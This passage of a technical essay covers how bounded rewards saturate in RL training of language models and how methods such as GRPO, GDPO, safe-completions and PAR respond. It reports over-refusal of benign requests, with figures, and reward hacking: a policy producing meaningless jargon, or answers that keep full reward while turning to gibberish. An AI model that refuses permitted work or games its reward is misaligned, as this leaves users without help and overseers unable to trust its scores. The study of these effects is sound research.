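Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect.

Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and gets it right seven times. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.125 / 0.331 = +0.38, and the wrong one has −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65.

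If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all eight answers are wrong, so GRPO can't learn from problems far beyond the policy's ability either.

### A trivial bonus at full strength

Suppose the policy writes four answers, all correct, and the developer adds style bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The mean reward is 1.015 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These are similar in size to the advantages in a group with two right and two wrong answers, which are +1 and −1. Dividing all four bonuses by ten would not change the advantages.

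If the first answer is wrong instead, the rewards are 0, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, and the advantages are −1.73, +0.55, +0.58 and +0.60. The gap between the second and fourth answers' advantages is 0.05, compared with 1.79 when all four were correct. The same difference in style therefore counts about 40 times as much when all four answers are correct.

This is the clearest mechanism so far by which saturation itself could push a policy towards secondary dimensions or spurious features. The policy could gain from length and flattery regardless of how much correctness could still improve, but here the bonus becomes powerful because correctness has reached its ceiling. This happens one problem at a time, so if the policy reliably solves 30% of its training problems, style already decides the updates on those problems while the average score is still low.

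The effect can be good if the bonus measures something useful, such as how short a proof is, because solved problems are good for learning it. But if the bonus comes from a judge whose marks vary at random by a few hundredths, the policy trains on noise at full strength. Capping high rewards so that they are exactly equal prevents this, but squeezing them together with a sigmoid doesn't, because the division spreads them out again.

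### Dropping solved problems or the division

*DAPO* (2025) introduced an algorithm that trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The rule counts correct answers and ignores any bonus, so it would drop the group of four correct answers. Dropping it removes the inflated style signal but also prevents the policy from learning anything useful, such as brevity, from problems it has solved.

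*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed "Dr. GRPO" ("GRPO done right"), which removes the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the style example then shrink to between −0.015 and +0.015, so the bonus stays as small as the developer intended. By comparison, in a group with seven of eight correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.125 and the wrong one has −0.875.

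The division was removed for a different reason, which the paper calls *difficulty bias*. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts, depending on how evenly its answers split between right and wrong. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, problems whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the one wrong answer in the group of eight, whose advantage is −2.65, but not of the group as a whole. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. By that measure, a group with seven of eight correct counts 66% as much as an evenly split one. Without the division, it would count 44% as much.

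GRPO has another bias, which can make answers longer even though the reward ignores length. It divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. With an advantage of −2.65, a wrong answer of 500 tokens has a penalty of 0.0053 per token, while one of 5,000 tokens has a penalty of only 0.00053. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and Dr. GRPO corrects this too. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that the bias may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, wrote longer and longer answers during training, though some of that length may have been useful reasoning. The bias depends on wrong answers, so it should weaken as correctness approaches its ceiling, which is the opposite of what the saturation argument implies.

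### Normalizing each reward separately

A group's total rewards can also hide which requirements each answer met. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format, and the policy writes two answers. GRPO assigns the same advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although an answer with 2 points meets both requirements. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by normalizing each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. Finally, it rescales the advantages across the whole batch of problems.

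GDPO doesn't make a trivial bonus any less powerful. In the group of four correct answers, the correctness advantages are all 0, and the style advantages still run from −1.34 to +1.34 before the final rescaling. It also gives style its full strength when some answers are wrong. Suppose one wrong answer has a style bonus of 0.03, and three correct answers have 0, 0.01 and 0.02:

| Answer | Correctness advantage | Style advantage | Sum |
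|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, bonus 0.03 | −1.73 | +1.34 | −0.39 |
| Correct, bonus 0 | +0.58 | −1.34 | −0.76 |
| Correct, bonus 0.01 | +0.58 | −0.45 | +0.13 |
| Correct, bonus 0.02 | +0.58 | +0.45 | +1.02 |

The plainest correct answer does worse than the wrong one. A developer can prevent this by multiplying the style advantage by a small weight, but shrinking the bonus itself no longer helps.

Even giving rewards different weights may not reliably control what a model prioritizes. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. An even smaller model learned the easier requirement first,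 earning almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps while its correctness, the more important requirement, dropped.

Paying for brevity only when the answer was correct worked better:

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct on AIME | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
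| GRPO, length rewarded if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version answered more AIME problems correctly than the starting model. Under this reward, correct answers to the same problem differ in score only by length, with shorter ones scoring higher, as the developer wants.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model to call external tools in a required format, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of responses had the correct format, and with GDPO 81% did. When they removed the division, as Dr. GRPO does, no responses had the correct format. They suggest that training became unstable. The division may also have been amplifying the format reward in groups where all the answers were equally right or wrong, and the model may have needed that amplification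 to learn the format.

### Putting correctness first

A developer can also rank the goals, so that a less important one counts only after the more important ones are satisfied. This is a *lexicographic* order, like a dictionary's, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, tried this with a model from the company Cohere that has about 30 billion parameters.

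They trained one expert model for correctness and reasoning quality and another for conciseness. The model they wanted to improve, the student, then wrote eight answers to each problem. A program checked each answer for correctness, then reasoning, then conciseness, and the first failed check determined which expert would correct it. Training moved the student's probabilities for each token towards that expert's. A short wrong answer therefore went to the reasoning expert and got no credit for being short. An answer that passed every check caused almost no change.

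Correctness has a known maximum, so a wrong answer fails the check even if the other seven answers in its group are wrong too. On a continuous score such as conciseness, an answer fails if it scores below the group's average. Unless all the scores are equal, some answer always fails, so the pressure for shorter answers has no natural end.

A further step removes any part of an expert's correction that works against a more important expert. With two experts, this step hardly ever applied, so nearly all of the effect came from the order of the checks.

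Jang and colleagues tested the models on three mathematics competitions. The conciseness score in the table falls from 1 towards 0.5 as an answer gets longer:

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Reasoning expert | 0.744 | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| Conciseness expert | 0.711 | 0.708 | 0.813 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
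| All rewards paid only if correct | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Lexicographic student | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.798 |

The student kept the reasoning expert's gains in accuracy and reasoning, along with 46.9% of the conciseness expert's gain. But the reasoning expert already had 39.2% of that gain, so the conciseness expert contributed little.

GDPO reduced the average answer from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens, and accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. This is a harsh test of GDPO, because it rewarded brevity even in wrong answers. In a fairer comparison, with the model that received its other rewards only for correct answers, the lexicographic student was about one point more accurate and three points better at reasoning, with nearly the same conciseness. Its accuracy ranged from 0.741 to 0.751 in three training runs, but the other methods had only one run each.

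There is no separate result for clarity, which was one of four parts of the reasoning score, along with valid steps, checking the answer and avoiding wasted effort. Jang and colleagues also trained an expert for clarity, but left it out because its explanations were not meaningfully clearer than the starting model's. The judge had only four marks for clarity, so smaller improvements may not have changed the score, and the result doesn't show that the explanations were already as clear as possible.

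In a longer order with four experts and five goals, accuracy rose to 0.748, and the score for valid reasoning steps rose from 0.755 to 0.805. The scores for checking and efficiency, which came later in the order, ended slightly below the starting model's. Jang and colleagues warn that a strict order can leave the later experts with too few answers, since they see only those that pass all the earlier checks.

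### Improvement after training accuracy reached its ceiling

A policy can sometimes still learn about correctness from a problem it always solves, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight answers to each copy.

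The model's accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% before step 100. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 other problems, kept rising:

| Training step | MATH500 accuracy | Final answer in the required box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 83.6% |
| 60 | 69.8% | 97.4% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 96.6% |
| 1,300 | 72.2% | 96.6% |
| 1,860 | 74.0% | 94.2% |

The average score on six mathematics tests rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. When the only training example was a geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Both increases came long after training accuracy had levelled off.

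This isn't a direct counterexample to the saturation argument, which concerns a score that keeps rising, because here the training score had stopped. But it shows that a developer can't assume correctness has stopped improving because the training reward has reached its ceiling. The model had reached the ceiling only on the sail problem and still had plenty of room to improve on others. Even on a much harder set of problems, scores can approach the maximum while there is still mathematics left to solve. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026.

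How the model could keep learning is less obvious, because GRPO gives no advantage to any answer in a fully correct group. One possible reason is that accuracy was slightly below 100%. If 99% of answers are correct, about 8% of groups of eight still contain a wrong one, or about ten of the 128 groups at each step. The wrong answers in those groups would have large negative advantages.

Wang and colleagues emphasize exploration. Their training included an *entropy* term, which encourages the model to vary its word choices. Without it, the model improved little after step 150. Adding it raised average test performance by 2.3 points, and sampling more varied answers during training added another 0.8. They suggest that rewarding correct answers to the solved problem keeps the model's reasoning sound while it tries different approaches, but they leave a rigorous analysis to future work. Weight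 decay, a common way to keep a network's parameters small, made little difference.

Much of the early improvement came from better formatting. The starting model often failed to give a final answer that a program could read, and about 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, accuracy rose to about 65%. Formatting doesn't seem to explain the later improvement, because the share of answers in the required box fell slightly after step 60 while accuracy kept rising. Accuracy was also almost the same when a language model graded the answers and ignored the box.

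The later gain on MATH500 was small, however, because accuracy had already risen by 34 of the eventual 38 points by step 60. Steps 1,540 and 2,000 also had the best average test results, and choosing the best of many steps makes an improvement look larger than it is. The 9.9-point gain is harder to attribute to chance. But the effect isn't universal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, another small model, got worse after about 100 steps of training on one example.

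Training on 1,209 problems gave the opposite pattern. Training accuracy still hadn't levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test results stopped improving significantly after about 1,000.

Answers can also get worse while the reward stays at its maximum. By step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages. These answers still received full reward. The model's answers to test problems remained readable.

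### Rewarding format alone

Format rewards don't always help accuracy. A small experiment on GSM8K rewarded Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct only for putting an answer between the requested tags, correct or not. Over 100 steps, the share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

Accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 at step 20, when the format score was 0.968. Most of the drop therefore happened before the format score reached its ceiling, and the more likely cause is that the reward left out correctness. In another run, where the reward weighted correctness at 0.7 and format at 0.3, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and the format score rose from 0.390 to 0.838.

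Each version had only one run, with 50 test problems. The accuracy measure also took the last number in a response as the answer, so a change in layout could explain some of the drop.

This result may differ from Wang and colleagues' because the models had to learn different things. Their model could often solve a problem but didn't finish its answer properly, so learning the format let it use an ability it already had. The smaller model could get the full reward without solving anything, and it may have learned to skip the reasoning because that was the easiest way to get the reward.

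## Safety and factual support, which a refusal can maximize

A model can get full marks for safety and factual support by saying less, or even by not answering at all, much as it can earn a format reward without solving the problem. If someone asks for the maximum dose of paracetamol, the reply "I can't help with questions about medication" is useless to them. But it contains no dangerous advice and no false claim, so a judge who checks only for those has to give it full marks. A refusal can't get full marks for correctness, because a fully correct answer has to do the task.

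### How pressure for safety produces refusals

Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*. It can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes, if the policy can't reliably predict what the judge will label harmful. Suppose the score is 0.9 × safety + 0.1 × helpfulness, where each is 0 or 1. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0.9. A full answer scores 1 if the judge labels it safe and 0.1 if not. If p is the chance that the judge labels the answer harmful, answering scores 1 − 0.9p on average, which beats refusing only when p is below about 11%.

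If the developer raises the weight on safety to 0.99, that threshold drops to about 1%. The policy then scores higher by refusing requests with a 5% risk, even though 95% of those answers would have been fine.

A safety test alone can't detect this loss. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models that call external tools and measured their risk and ability to use the tools. GLM-4.7-Flash's average risk was 37.1% before training. The lowest it reached was 6.9%, in a run that scored 0.0% on ordinary tool use and that the researchers marked as a failure. Another of their training methods rewarded completed answers using only a safety judge's verdict. It broke GLM-4.7-Flash too, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's tool-use score only from 83.7% to 79.2%. So a safety-only reward doesn't always produce a useless model, at least in a short training run.

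### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI changed its safety training partly because refusals depended too much on how a user worded a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the other.

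Their alternative, *safe-completion training*, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s,

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor violations fall in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example with a safer alternative.

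The table compares this product with two weighted sums, using invented scores:

| Answer | s | h | Product | 0.5s + 0.5h | 0.9s + 0.1h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Safe, helpful answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Unsafe, helpful answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The safety-heavy sum strongly discourages the unsafe answer, but a bare refusal scores almost as high as a helpful reply. The product gives the helpful reply seven times the refusal's score.

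For these three answers, the equal-weight sum equals half the product plus 0.5, so an algorithm such as GRPO would treat the two scores identically. But if an unsafe answer's helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 1, the sum rises from 0.25 to 0.5 while the product stays at 0, so only the sum rewards the policy for making dangerous instructions more detailed.

One weakness of the product is that it scores the bare refusal only 0.1 above the unsafe answer. It works well only if the policy can already write safe, helpful replies, which is presumably one reason to teach such replies by example first. The product also isn't a strict safety constraint, because a fully helpful answer with a minor violation (s = 0.8) scores 0.8, more than the safe answer's 0.7.

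### What safe-completion training changed

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each.

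In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Safety changed little on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Helpfulness, measured only on safe answers, rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than 1 point out of 4 on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts follows from the grading scale, which gives 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety education and 3 for useful alternatives, so a model that learns to explain its refusals gains a point.

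The failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on these prompts, safety stayed the same while helpfulness rose by about half a point.

Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

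| Comparison | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers may prefer a refusal with alternatives partly because it is longer than a bare one, but they probably also value the alternatives themselves. In the controlled comparison, safety barely changed and much of the improvement came from helpfulness, which is neither secondary nor spurious. This counts against the fifth premise of the saturation argument.

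*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Such replies can still fail the user. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs its human evaluators to count a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports how often several models gave harmless replies to harmful requests and how often they refused benign ones. It gives results both for the models alone, through the developer API, and for the models on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

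| Model | Harmless replies: API | Harmless replies: claude.ai | Over-refusal: API | Over-refusal: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

Both rates are higher on claude.ai for every model, as you would expect if extra caution causes extra refusals. The system prompt may not be the only cause, because some models' "thinking" settings also differed.

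Benign requests are far more common than harmful ones, so even a small increase in over-refusal can mean many extra refusals. If Opus 5 received 100 benign requests on sensitive topics for every harmful one, moving from the API to claude.ai would add about 17 refusals of benign requests for each harmful reply prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the harm is serious.

Over-refusal is much more common on some specialist topics. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses matched requests about protein design that differ mainly in whether the target is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen or something in between. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the benign requests and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both refused 100% of the requests in the riskiest group, so Opus 4.7's extra caution couldn't raise that figure.

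This looks like saturation, but refusing all of the riskiest requests isn't necessarily ideal, because they also had a legitimate research purpose. The result also doesn't show why refusals increased. Weidener and colleagues measured the whole service, including any filters, and nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in wording that suggested a few standard templates. The change may have come from a filter rather than from training.

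A later results page, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, reports a benign refusal rate of 57% for Opus 4.8, though two of the three judges had been replaced. Anthropic's own test reports 0.35% for the same model on the API. Anthropic tested the model without its production safeguards and on a much wider range of topics, so both figures can be right. A biologist can learn very little from a low over-refusal rate on general prompts about how often the model will refuse their own benign requests.

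A model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests. Grok 4.20 refused all 75 attempts at clearly harmful biology requests but only 3% of the benign ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, with no clear change in over-refusal. However, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

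### Answers that shrink to stay supported

Rewarding factual support can shorten answers without turning them into refusals. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an answer G = 1 if it contained no unsupported or contradicted sentences, and G = 0 otherwise. Support could come from a supplied document or, if there was none, from reliable general knowledge.

Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A 20-sentence answer then earns the reward 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and a five-sentence answer earns it 77% of the time. Cutting 15 sentences more than doubles the average reward without making any remaining sentence more reliable.

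In early runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, but this only rules out the most extreme shortening. They also tried adding other terms to the reward:

- *General signs of detail.* The reward was G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × W, where F is the number of supported sentences. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise.
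- *Coverage of a rubric.* Each question had a list of required and optional points. Coverage C is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer. Once all of them are there, the share of optional points adds up to 0.2 more.
- *A combination.* The reward was 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W.

They also trained a version on C alone. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-4B over four tests:

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences |
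|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support and general detail | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Combination | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

The coverage-only reward caused the opposite problem, similar to the loss of precision in rubric-trained medical answers. The combined reward improved both support and coverage over the starting model, but it lost most of the gain in support.

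About 70% of the drop in coverage with the support-only reward comes from one test, in which models answered biographical questions from memory. Coverage on that test fell below 0.05 with every reward, including coverage only, so the support reward can't fully explain the drop. On the other three tests, average coverage fell from 0.48 to 0.43 with support only and rose to 0.65 with the combination.

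Answers shrank most clearly on FACTS Grounding, a test that supplies the model with documents. With the support-only reward, the share of fully supported answers rose from 44% to 81%, while the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 9.5 to 4.6.

The DeepSeek model showed a similar pattern. Both rewards without a rubric cut its answers from about 19 factual sentences to about nine, and the combination raised support and coverage above their starting values. The exact figures are less reliable, because several differ between the paper's main table and its appendix.

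The combination discourages shortening the response. If a rubric has ten required points, covering one more adds 0.4 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.032 to the reward. A 5% risk that the extra sentence is unsupported lowers the expected reward by at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so adding the sentence still raises the expected reward.

Wang and colleagues report that multiplying coverage by support worked less well on other tasks, which seems to contradict OpenAI's approach, but the conditions differed. Only about one in five of the Qwen model's answers was fully supported before training, so multiplying would have scored the rest at zero, whatever their coverage. OpenAI's safety score allows partial credit, and most answers in its tests were already safe. The harm a failure can do also matters. A reader might accept one doubtful sentence in a thorough answer, but thoroughness doesn't make up for instructions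 that help someone build a weapon.

In both cases, answers got worse before the bounded quality reached its maximum. After training with the support-only reward, 59% of the Qwen model's answers still contained an unsupported sentence.

### Does safety have a ceiling?

A single reply can be free of harm, but a model's safety is harder to determine because it depends on how the model responds to every prompt it might receive, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

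*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, describes the company's test of harmful requests as saturated at 99.78%. The newer models in the table above score 96 to 97% on the API, possibly because Anthropic has since updated the test. Conversations can also expose failures that don't appear in single requests. Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 100% of single harmful requests about child safety, but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 86% of longer conversations on the API.

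Suppose a developer reduces failures on hostile prompts from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. The average safety score rises from 0.999 to 0.999999, a gain of less than 0.001. But across 10 million hostile prompts, the number of failures falls from 10,000 to 10. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once before the change and a 0.1% chance after it.

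Such improvements are hard to measure. Several models in Weidener and colleagues' study refused all 75 attempts at clearly harmful requests, but the 95% confidence interval for their refusal rate runs from 95.1% to 100%. A developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in 1,000,000.

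Rare failures are also hard to learn from. If GRPO samples eight answers per prompt and one answer in 1,000 fails, about one group in 125 contains a failure. If one answer in 1,000,000 fails, about one group in 125,000 does. As with solved mathematics problems, the other rewards determine the update in nearly all the remaining groups.

If the average score matters, safety is bounded and 99.9% is close to the ceiling. Rewarding safety further can then gain very little and may cause over-refusal, so a developer might reasonably stop beyond some threshold. If the number or severity of failures matters instead, each tenfold reduction is a substantial improvement, and there is no obvious point to stop.

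I think the second reading is better for failures that could do serious harm, but it doesn't quite make safety open-ended, because the best possible failure rate is zero and a model that refuses everything achieves it. Nobody knows how low the rate can go while the model still answers harmless requests well. Important work may therefore remain when the safety score is flat near 1, but even a thousandfold reduction in failures can't explain a large further rise in the average score.

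## Rewards designed to stop paying at a ceiling

A developer who decides that a quality is good enough can change the reward so that further gains in that quality add little or nothing to it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in what they limit (the whole score, each quality or each criterion) and in whether the limit stays fixed during training.

### Log-sigmoid rewards

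Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start with an ordinary Bradley-Terry score r. For each prompt they choose a reference score r_ref, which stands for an answer that is good enough, and they train on

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

The difference r − r_ref is the *centred* reward. The value of u rises almost point for point with r when r is well below the reference, and flattens just below 0 when r is well above it. Raising the centred reward from −2 to −1 increases u by 0.81, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases u by only 0.03.

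Suppose separate reward models give an answer centred rewards of −2 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. If the rewards are simply added, an extra point of either raises the total by the same amount. If each reward is put through a log-sigmoid before adding, an extra point of helpfulness raises the total about 27 times as much as an extra point of harmlessness, so the policy gains most by improving the weaker quality.

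Under Bradley-Terry, sigmoid(r − r_ref) is the chance that an annotator prefers the answer to the reference, and Wang and colleagues call an answer "good" in some respect if it wins that comparison. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for any given answer, the chance that it is good in both respects is the product of the two chances. The transformed scores are the logarithms of these chances, so a policy that maximizes their sum maximizes the log of the chance that its answer is good in both respects.

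In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good in each of two respects, and another has a 45% chance in one and a 99% chance in the other. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both, so ideal training on the raw sum would leave the answers' relative probability unchanged. But the first answer has an 81% chance of being good in both respects, and the second has a 45% chance. Ideal training on the transformed sum with β = 1 would therefore raise the first answer's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 1.8.

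The transform also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already excellent. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Training on the raw score makes the better answer ten times as probable relative to the other, while training on the transformed score makes it only 1% more probable. A learned reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such answers.

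Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The reference for harmlessness was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. The transformed reward gave better win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the starting model. It also led to fewer lists and fewer recommendations to see a professional, which the raw reward had encouraged. Centring alone didn't help, and the log-sigmoid without centring made results worse, probably because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero.

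### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues leave out the logarithm. Their reward, Preference As Reward (PAR), is

r_PAR = sigmoid(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of the starting model's answer to the same prompt. PAR is therefore the reward model's estimate of the chance that the new answer beats the old one, and it can't exceed 1. By default, they average over ten reference answers, but a single one worked about as well.

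The table shows how much an answer gains from one extra point of raw reward:

| Rise in centred reward | Raw | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| −2 to −1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The two transforms are nearly the same well above the reference, but below it, PAR barely rewards making a terrible answer slightly less terrible. PAR is also less suitable for adding up several qualities, because an answer certain to win on one quality and lose on the other would get a total of 1, the same as an answer with an even chance on both.

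Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 examples using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates in the table are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward in training | Win rate against starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|
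| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to running mean ± one deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The model collapsed when trained on the raw reward. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it replied with a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. Another model from the same study, asked to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas, described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but compared no prices. The raw score kept rising while the win rate fell. This is reward hacking, but nothing suggests that such a small model had first become as correct as it could.

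The exact shape of the sigmoid doesn't seem essential for preventing this. Capping the raw reward at 5, min(r, 5), also reduced the damage. The log-sigmoid did worse than the starting model after the adjustment for length, though its unadjusted win rate was 53.8%. Unlike PAR, it has no lower limit, and its reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so the reward flattened out later. These differences could explain why it did worse than PAR.

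Two members of the team also judged 200 pairs of answers from a separate experiment with PAR. Counting a tie as half a win, they preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time. The figure from GPT-5-nano, the language-model judge in that experiment, was 68.5%, so the preference doesn't seem to be an artefact of automated judging.

### Limits that move with the policy

The clipped reward in the table is

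min(μ + s, max(μ − s, r)),

where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores so far. It has an upper limit at every moment of training, yet the policy did as badly as with no limit.

Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no answer can earn more than 1. If the policy learns to pad its answers and the mean rises to 3, the limit rises to 4, and further padding earns full reward again. Such a limit restricts how far one answer can stand out from recent ones, but the average score can still rise without end, so it isn't a ceiling in the sense used here.

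Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also uses limits that move:

(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

Here the reward never exceeds 1, however high the raw scores go, and each new record widens the range, so further gains earn less. If the range widens from 10 points to 20, an extra raw point earns 0.05 instead of 0.1. This may be why the method reached 67.0%. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass through the data, however, its win rate declined, while PAR's stayed high. PAR's reference comes from the starting model, so its limit doesn't move.

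### Holding each reward at a threshold

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024) studies rewards that combine several reward models, each of which may be useful only up to some threshold. It places the limit where a higher score no longer indicates higher quality.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find and use such a threshold for a single reward model. The developer first trains a policy to maximize the reward with no KL penalty, and plots its scores against those of a more trusted "gold" model. The point where the gold score stops improving gives the threshold θ. A second policy then stays as close as possible to the starting model while its reward reaches θ. With several rewards, the objective can take the form

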